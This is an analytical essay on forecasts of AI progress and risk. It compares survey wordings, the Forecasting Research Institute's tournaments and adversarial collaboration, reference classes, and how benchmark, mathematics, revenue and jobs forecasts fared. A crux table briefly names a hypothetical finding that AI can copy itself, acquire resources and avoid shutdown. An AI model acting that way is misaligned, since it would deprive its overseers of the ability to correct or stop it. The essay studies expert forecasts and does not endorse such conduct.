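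Combining the questions prevents this kind of selection, but the combined date of 2073 depends on giving the two wordings equal weight, and nothing in the data justifies that weight over another. If the FAOL respondents were forecasting adoption, their answers should not count towards a date for feasibility. If the HLMI respondents failed to think of the hardest tasks, their answers deserve less weight. Until someone finds out why the answers differ, publishing both dates is more informative than publishing a compromise. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on this question undefined or unstable, instead of saying that experts disagree.

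His other proposal, which is easier to accept, is that reports should show how widely individual answers vary. A confidence interval around the average does not show this, because with thousands of respondents it can be narrow even if they disagree widely. In his combined analysis, the middle half of researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

### What to check before quoting a survey date

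The common claim that AI researchers expect AGI by 2047 comes from an AI Impacts survey that asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is a higher standard than matching people across most cognitive work. The survey called this high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for a machine that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person. The label alone therefore does not identify the event being forecast. The AI Impacts forecast also depends on science continuing undisturbed.

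Saying that researchers "expect" HLMI by 2047 leaves out the probability they gave for that date, which was 50%. The same researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, which matters more to anyone preparing for an early arrival. It also helps to know whether respondents named years or probabilities, since that changes the forecast from 17 years to 34, and whether the organisers asked a similar question in other words, since that moves the date from 2047 to 2116. If a source gives only one of these results, the original paper will usually have the others.

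Survey results also depend on when people answered and how the analyst combined their answers. The 2047 date comes from an October 2023 survey, before most of the recent progress in AI, and is based on an average of probabilities from people who disagree widely. A fair summary is that in late 2023, AI researchers on average gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, while other researchers, asked about every occupation instead, gave even odds by 2116.

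## How much of the disagreement comes from reference classes

Two people who give different forecasts about AI may disagree in four ways:

- They may have different targets, so that one is forecasting AI that passes certain tests and the other AI that can replace every worker.
- They may use different reference classes for the same target.
- They may give different weight to the inside view. One starts from a base rate and hardly moves from it, while the other lets a detailed argument override it.
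- They may read new evidence differently, so that the same test result alarms one and reassures the other.

To find out how much reference classes contribute, researchers need people who answer the same question with the same information and still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to this with a tournament in 2022, a smaller project in 2023 and its current expert panel.

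### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks took part. They revised their forecasts over four stages while discussing them in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good written arguments. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts, so for distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

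One question was when a single "advanced AI" system would pass four tests. It had to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Another question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists.

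| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 87% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The 14-year gap in dates is small compared with the uncertainty within each group. Superforecasters gave a 90% range of 2035 to 2120 for advanced AI, and AI experts gave 2029 to 2100. The groups disagreed much more about risk, with the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

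Four months of discussion brought the superforecasters closer to one another but not much closer to the experts. The spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the spread among AI experts rose by 35%. Only nine AI experts gave a date, so one or two large revisions could explain the rise.

Some of the teams' arguments were about reference classes. Forecasters who expected AI soon pointed to its recent progress, and others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past. Some also cited the poor record of earlier forecasts of advanced AI. But a list of arguments doesn't show how much each one changed anyone's forecast.

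### The adversarial collaboration

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for worrying about AI. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy. They chose people who already disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence about researchers or forecasters in general.

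The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and holding video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, not because a sceptic had persuaded them.

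By the end, each group could list the other's main arguments much as that group did. Simple misunderstanding therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap, although people can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing.

### How much depends on the target

The median forecast in each group was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work. The groups disagreed about what would follow, and the size of that disagreement depends on the outcome and deadline being forecast.

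| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptical | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Extinction, loss of half the population or very low wellbeing, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| The same three outcomes, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

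When the question covers disasters milder than existential catastrophe, most of the disagreement between the concerned participants and the sceptics disappears if it is measured as a ratio. In percentage points, however, the gap by 2100 is wider for the milder disasters, and it falls below 20 points only when the deadline moves to a thousand years away. On either measure, the two groups agree much more about whether AI will eventually do severe harm than about whether it will do so this century. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

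A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found those last two dates hard to interpret. The reader was unsure whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers that served their interests, or if they gradually merged with machines. The 405-year gap may therefore include some disagreement about what the question meant.

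The same superforecasters gave very different answers for different targets. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who later completed a follow-up survey gave advanced AI an even chance of arriving by 2060. In the survey, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace human labour completely or bring about a comparable transformation. The second target is much more demanding, but the survey also lacked the tournament's rewards and teamwork, which may have affected the answers.

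The Forecasting Research Institute has since given its panel of experts and superforecasters a single definition of AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

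These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. With an 80% chance that it does, the experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% in about 2057. The forecasts also include any delay between AGI arriving and most of the panel recognising it.

Using a single definition, experts and superforecasters were three years apart, and the superforecasters expected AGI sooner. In 2022 they had been 14 years apart, with the superforecasters expecting it later. The two projects used different experts and different definitions, so the comparison isn't a clean measure of change. But the later result counts against the idea that superforecasters' habit of starting from base rates always leads them to later dates.

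Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain part of the disagreement about AGI, but that a substantial part has other causes. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### What participants wrote about base rates

Both sides in the adversarial collaboration agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within a century. Concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

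Both sides cited historical precedents. Sceptics pointed to the slow adoption of new technologies, and one mentioned the fear that computers would fail in 2000. Concerned participants pointed to the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Some of them also distrusted base rates in general. One, whom the institute calls Wesley, wrote that different reference classes give different starting points, which should make people doubt any extremely confident starting point.

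Another concerned participant, Teshi, noticed that the two sides multiplied different things. Sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If four separate things must go wrong and each has an 18% chance, the chance of extinction is about 0.1%. Teshi's side listed everything that would have to go right. If three things must go right and each has a 90% chance, the chance of failure is about 27%. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' starting medians, even though neither 18% nor 90% is an unusual estimate. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, which is doubtful, since an AI able to defeat one safeguard could probably defeat others.

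People choose between these calculations based on which outcome they treat as the default, and that default can come from a reference class. Someone who compares AI with past technologies will treat survival as the default and ask how AI could be fatal, whereas someone who thinks of extinct mammals will ask how humanity could survive.

In a recorded call, two participants shared a base rate and still disagreed. Wesley told a sceptic, Blake, that it would take something extraordinary to knock humanity off course, which is close to the sceptics' starting point. But Wesley thought that an AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees would be extraordinary enough, and wanted to discuss the details. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving a lot of probability for possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. Wesley asked why nearly all of those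 possibilities should turn out well for humans. They disagreed about how much weight to give the inside view, that is, how far a detailed argument should move someone from a shared starting point.

The project shows that people who disagree about AI risk also use different reference classes, but not that the reference classes cause the disagreement. The institute recruited people for the conclusions they already held and asked for their reasons afterwards. Someone who feared AI for another reason might therefore find the extinction of mammals a persuasive comparison, while someone who didn't fear it might prefer a comparison with the year 2000. Rosenberg and colleagues say they do not know why the groups reason so differently, and suggest that knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives may all contribute.

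In the one recorded case of a base rate changing a forecast, a concerned participant lowered an estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared. So a reference class can affect someone's forecast of AI risk, but one person out of 22 is too few to estimate how much of the gap such effects explain. Nobody has measured how much weight the participants gave to the inside view either, so we can't tell whether that weight or the choice of reference class matters more.

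### Different readings of new evidence

If the two groups differed only in their starting points, strong evidence should eventually bring their forecasts together. The institute therefore asked them to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe. Participants and staff proposed about 250. The participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event it described was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if that event happened.

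The researchers then paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated the expected effect of each answer on a pair's disagreement. All but one of the questions below have a deadline of 2030.

| Event | Concerned: chance | Sceptical: chance | Expected change in the median pair's disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% smaller |
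| A robot controlled by AI assembles a complicated model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% smaller |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% smaller |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0.1% smaller |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | 5.3% larger |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 10.3% larger |

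Even the best of these questions should remove only about 5% of the disagreement. The percentages cannot be added, because the institute did not ask what people would think if several of the events happened.

The forecasts of Blake and Yael, a concerned participant, illustrate the calculation. Blake gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and Yael gave it 22.9%. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Yael's figure rises to 30.5%, and if it does not, hers falls to 19.4%. Blake's stays at about 0.2% in both cases. Yael put the chance that METR would find them at 31.5% and Blake put it at 15%, which the institute combined into 22%. Using that probability, the expected gap between their catastrophe forecasts shrinks by about one percentage point.

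That small reduction comes almost entirely from combining their two estimates. By Yael's own numbers, Yael's forecast will still average 22.9% after METR reports, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect new evidence to shift their forecast in a particular direction. The expected gap narrows only because the calculation gives some weight to Blake's view that METR will probably find nothing. Most of the convergence would therefore come from concerned people lowering their forecasts after a few uneventful years. If METR did find the abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

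The sceptics' low starting points also limit how much the answer to any question can be expected to change their forecasts. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a one-in-ten chance that they will ever raise that estimate to 1%.

For some questions, the groups disagreed about what the answer would mean. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 6% if the named safety researchers became much less worried, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. People within each group also disagreed about what very fast economic growth would mean. Ten of the 22 said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people can control powerful AI, and others as a sign that more dangerous AI would follow.

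These figures record what people said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts during the project because of the attention politicians were paying to AI.

In the 2026 panel, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, about nine months apart, to predict where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them.

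People using the scale judge, in effect, which earlier development AI will most resemble. By spring 2026, experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same answers about how large AI's effects will be. Experts gave level 8 a 35% chance and level 9 a 24% chance, and superforecasters gave 34% and 23%. But people can reach the same level from different reference classes, and the panel did not record which past cases they had used.

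### Economic growth at a given level of AI

People who agree about what AI will be able to do may still disagree about its effects. Conditional questions can separate disagreement about capabilities from disagreement about effects. Suppose one economist expects growth of 7% a year if AI advances rapidly and another expects 5%, and both expect 2% otherwise. If the first gives rapid progress a 50% chance and the second gives it 10%, their overall forecasts are 4.5% and 2.3%. If both gave it 30%, their forecasts would be 3.5% and 2.9%. About a quarter of the original gap would remain, all of it from their different views of how rapid progress affects growth.

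The survey after the 2022 tournament allows a rough version of this calculation. Respondents separately estimated the probability that AI able to replace human labour or bring about a comparable transformation would exist by 2070, and the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by then. If such growth requires such AI, dividing the median probability for growth by the median for AI gives an approximate chance of explosive growth once the AI exists.

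| Median forecast for 2070 | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can replace human labour | 13% | 25% |
| Growth above 15% in a year | 3.8% | 16% |
| Implied chance of such growth, given such AI | 29% | 64% |

On these figures, the groups disagree about AI's economic effects at least as much as about its arrival. The estimate is fragile, because the ratio of two medians need not match what any individual believes. Some answers were also inconsistent. The median AI expert gave a 15% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only a 5% chance by 2100, although the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070.

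The adversarial collaboration supports the same conclusion. The two groups gave almost equal chances of powerful AI by 2100, but the concerned group's median probability of growth above 15% by 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. Every forecast in the concerned group was higher than every sceptic's. Timing may explain part of this gap, since a sceptic could expect powerful AI to arrive between 2070 and 2100. Sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

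### Why the parts do not add up to 100%

The survey figures also show why nobody can simply divide the disagreement into shares. The two groups' forecasts of explosive growth are 12.2 points apart. If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 25% chance of AI that can replace labour and changed nothing else, their growth forecast would rise from 3.8% to 7.3%, closing 3.5 points of the gap. If they adopted only the experts' 64% chance of growth given such AI, it would rise to 8.3%, closing 4.5 points. The remaining 4.2 points would close only if they adopted both.

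The choice of reference class, such as past technologies or extinct mammals, probably matters a great deal to forecasters who stay close to the base rate and very little to those who trust a detailed inside-view argument about how AI will behave.

Researchers could measure the effects of both the reference class and the inside view by randomly varying which history people read before they forecast the same event, then giving everyone the same detailed argument about AI. The size of each person's revision would indicate how much weight they give to the inside view.

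## Which reference classes have forecast AI progress best

Enough AI predictions have reached their target dates to compare the accuracy of reference classes on four kinds of outcome: scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), research achievements, company revenue, and effects on the wider economy. The recent trend in AI's own results has been the best guide to benchmarks and mathematics, although forecasters who used it often still underestimated the pace of progress. The low rate at which people solve famous problems was a poor guide to AI's progress in mathematics. The slow spread of earlier technologies has so far been a good guide to AI's effects on jobs and economic output.

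Where a survey did not record reasons, the link between a forecast and a reference class is only an inference from the number.

### Benchmarks

The oldest large set of forecasts comes from the 2022 persuasion tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Four of those 38 were about AI tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

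| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI did much better than either group expected. Superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance and experts gave it 8.6%. On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, those forecasts score 1.91 and 1.67. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.5.

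The link to reference classes is this report's inference. Some participants argued in 2022 that others were giving too much weight to AI's recent progress, and people who relied on longer records would tend to give low probabilities like these. General pessimism about technology does not explain the result, because the superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

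The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen and about quantities that change slowly. The comparison covers all 38 questions, so it does not show how well trend extension did on AI alone, but assuming no change would clearly have failed on the four AI tests.

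Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people, mostly recruited through its newsletter and posts on X, predicted the best scores at the end of that year. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far sooner than most researchers did.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
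| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark forecasts were mostly right. Two were almost exact, and the others missed by 7 to 20 points. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result upwards after its review. The errors went in both directions, still a clear improvement on 2022.

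A few dozen respondents explained their answers. On Cybench, where the group was furthest off, many reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending its trend, and some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Looking at the trend seems to have helped on this test. On SWE-bench Verified, however, some respondents used earlier benchmarks as their reference class and forecast scores that were too high, because scores on those benchmarks had usually risen quickly through the middle of the range.

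LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, did worse. Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd reports that these forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, but models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasters who extend the recent trend still have to choose a scale and a starting point. Todd says he had not fully appreciated how progress looks on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. A similar scale uses the odds of solving a problem, which also allows for scores levelling off near 100%. FrontierMath scores rose from about 2% to about 40% in the year to the end of 2025, and adding points at the same pace for nine more months gives just under 70%. The odds rose about 33-fold, from 1:49 to about 2:3, and the same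 growth for nine months gives 90%, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% in December 2024, and a forecaster who started from that score would have predicted only 54%, even using odds.

The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each extra problem added almost seven points. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. The experts' forecast was too low on either figure, but the size of the error depends on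 a few problems.

Forecasts of METR's time horizons are easier to interpret. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the longest task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. That is about 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months, which matches the trend since 2019. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd predicted six hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

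The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success. A horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 that doubled every seven months would reach eight hours in September 2027. So the experts expected a slowdown even from the older trend, as did the superforecasters, who said 2028, and the public, who said 2037.

### Mathematics

Mathematics gives the best comparison because several groups predicted nearly the same achievement and some of them explained their reasoning. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents predicted that AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in 27 years. In the December 2024 survey, the forecast was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The second survey's forecast was about 28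 years too late, even though the solution was less than two years away at the time.

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents also expected it to take 22 years before AI could prove theorems publishable in top journals, but only 17 before it could install the electrical wiring in a new house. They seem to have judged how hard each task would be for machines by how hard it is for people, though the survey did not record their reasons. This may have misled them about both tasks, because progress in robotics has a separate history from progress in language models.

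LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, and recorded their reasons. The median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many people with low forecasts cited a base rate: mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize was announced. People with high forecasts mostly ignored that record or argued that AI had changed the situation. They cited Olympiad gold medals, rising FrontierMath scores, and a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

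One solution in 25 years is a rate of about 4% a year. If that rate had continued from the time of the survey, the chance that anyone would solve another problem would have been about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The first two figures nearly match the median expert's. This may be a coincidence, because the median combines forecasts from people who reasoned differently and the base rate covers solutions with or without AI. But it shows that the panel's short-term forecast allowed for hardly any acceleration.

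The dispute was about whether test problems belong in the same class as open problems. One mathematician on the panel objected that gifted teenagers solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Todd, who had a similar doubt, expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. The gap lasted little more than a year, from the Olympiad golds of July 2025 to the solutions of autumn 2026.

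Forecasters had already underestimated progress on the tests themselves. When FrontierMath launched in December 2024, models scored 2%. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who worked on FrontierMath's hardest problems, people then expected models to stay below 5% for years, but within months models were scoring between 10% and 25%. In late 2024, traders on the play-money market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* gave a 15% chance that models would first reach 80% in 2026. By mid-2025, they gave it 41%. The timing suggests that the traders were following the scores, though their reasons are not on record.

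Hassabis, who knew the field from the inside, also came close. In January 2025, he said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving a Millennium problem, which press reports later identified as Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it 20 months after his forecast. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. Neither expert was relying mainly on a reference class.

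Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, describes how he weighed this evidence in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He rejected the rate of one solution in 25 years because the problems are about a century old on average, much older than the prize, which makes the record even worse. He was unsure how relevant benchmarks were. Hassabis's statement most influenced Mayland's forecast of 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

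Mayland's 2% was for a different target from the one in the AI Impacts surveys. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof from autumn 2026 cannot meet those conditions by the end of 2027, so Mayland will score almost perfectly on that question even though AI solved the problems earlier than most people expected. The 2030 question could resolve either way, since the institute took more than seven years to recognise the one earlier solution.

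Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has similarly strict terms, since it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In early 2025 its median date was December 2033. By mid-2026, a few months before the solutions, the median had moved to December 2035. Only 17 people had contributed, so one or two of them could have caused the shift. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* page had a simpler question, which was whether the next Millennium problem to be solved would be solved by AI, regardless of the date. In late 2024, 225 forecasters gave this a 40% chance.

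### Revenue

AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecasters expected, even when they extended a recent trend. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who gave reasons expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so a better starting point would have removed only about a fifth of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold.

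Superforecasters also underestimated AI revenue for 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but according to Todd the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The superforecasters' reference class is not recorded. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies together may have been too high. OpenAI also seems to have overestimated its own revenue. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

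### Output, jobs and software

Reference classes that imply slow change have given the best forecasts of AI's effect on the economy as a whole. Todd reports that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there have been none. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly based a forecast of slow change on electricity and other general-purpose technologies, but for most of the other forecasters, any link to that class is inferred.

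In software, a large gain in one task can shrink before it reaches the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). One reason, according to an Ars Technica report listed in *The Wire*, is that people still have to review the code, which takes up much of the time that AI saves. This resembles what happened in early electric factories, where owners replaced the engine but kept the old layout.

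Slow reference classes have done well on economic questions, but this is weaker evidence for them than it looks, because people who expect fast progress predicted the same thing. Todd thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, yet he wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue as normal for a while. Cotra's scenario, in which companies first use AI mainly for AI research, also implies little economic effect at this stage. An economy little changed by AI in 2026 is therefore consistent with both a slow transition and one that starts late and then moves quickly.

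Some signs also point to faster change. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. New graduates and others with up to a year of experience made up 7% of new hires at 15 large technology companies when LEAP asked about them in late 2025, down from 15% in 2023. Some panellists blamed AI and others general economic conditions. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040.

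The next few years should provide better tests. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises a LEAP forecast that white-collar employment will grow by 2% by 2030, whereas some industry leaders predict overall unemployment of at least 10 to 20% by then. The LEAP panel also expects driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Mayland combined the usual S-shaped spread of new technologies with a growth rate of one doubling a year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, and Mayland thinks the difference comes from the time it takes to build cars and satisfy regulators in one city after another.

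### Forecasts that were too fast

Most of the clearest overestimates predicted that AI would replace workers or surpass people in general. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The four misses were:

- AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021
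- Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The site does not give these men's reference classes, and it lists the "loudest" public predictions, which are probably more extreme than most. Todd, by contrast, thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

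*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also overestimated the pace of early progress. It described a rapid rise to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

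By August 2026, later data had led Lifland and colleagues to raise the estimate to 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario gave the largest AI company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was already earning about $65 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. That calculation depends on METR's estimate, which is much less certain than a revenue figure.

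### Would a mixture have done better?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a mixture of reference classes would have beaten each class on its own. The nearest evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute combined people's forecasts by taking the median. The medians were much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, by about one standard deviation. They may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but they did not beat extending the trend. Combining people's forecasts also differs from combining classes, because many of the people may have relied on the same class.

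An invented example shows what mixing reference classes could and could not do. Suppose the recent trend in AI implies a 60% chance of a mathematical breakthrough and a 60% chance of a large rise in unemployment, while records of slower change imply a 10% chance of each. The breakthrough happens, but the rise in unemployment does not.

| Method | Brier score, breakthrough | Brier score, unemployment | Average |
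|---|---|---|---|
| Recent AI trend for both | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Slower record for both | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Equal mixture for both | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Trend for mathematics, slower record for jobs | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The mixture avoids the worst scores, but a forecaster who matches the class to the outcome does much better. Forecasters could have justified this matching in advance, because a computer can check a proof immediately, whereas firms need time to reorganise. But few applied that reasoning to mathematics before 2026, and the right match is easier to find once the results are known.

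### Limits of the scoring

The same improvements in language models contributed to all four AI results in the 2022 tournament, so the results count as fewer than four separate tests. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 for the full set and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, which would favour the experts by a factor of 65. If they amount to one piece of evidence, the factor is only between two and four. The two groups were also almost equally accurate across all the tournament's resolved questions.

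The choice of questions also makes extending recent trends look more accurate than it would on abilities chosen at random. Survey designers tend to pick benchmarks on which models have begun to improve, because a test where every model scores zero makes an uninteresting question. These benchmarks also consist mainly of tidy problems with quick feedback. Epoch AI warns that a high score on RE-Bench does not mean that AI can do research on real systems with millions of lines of code.

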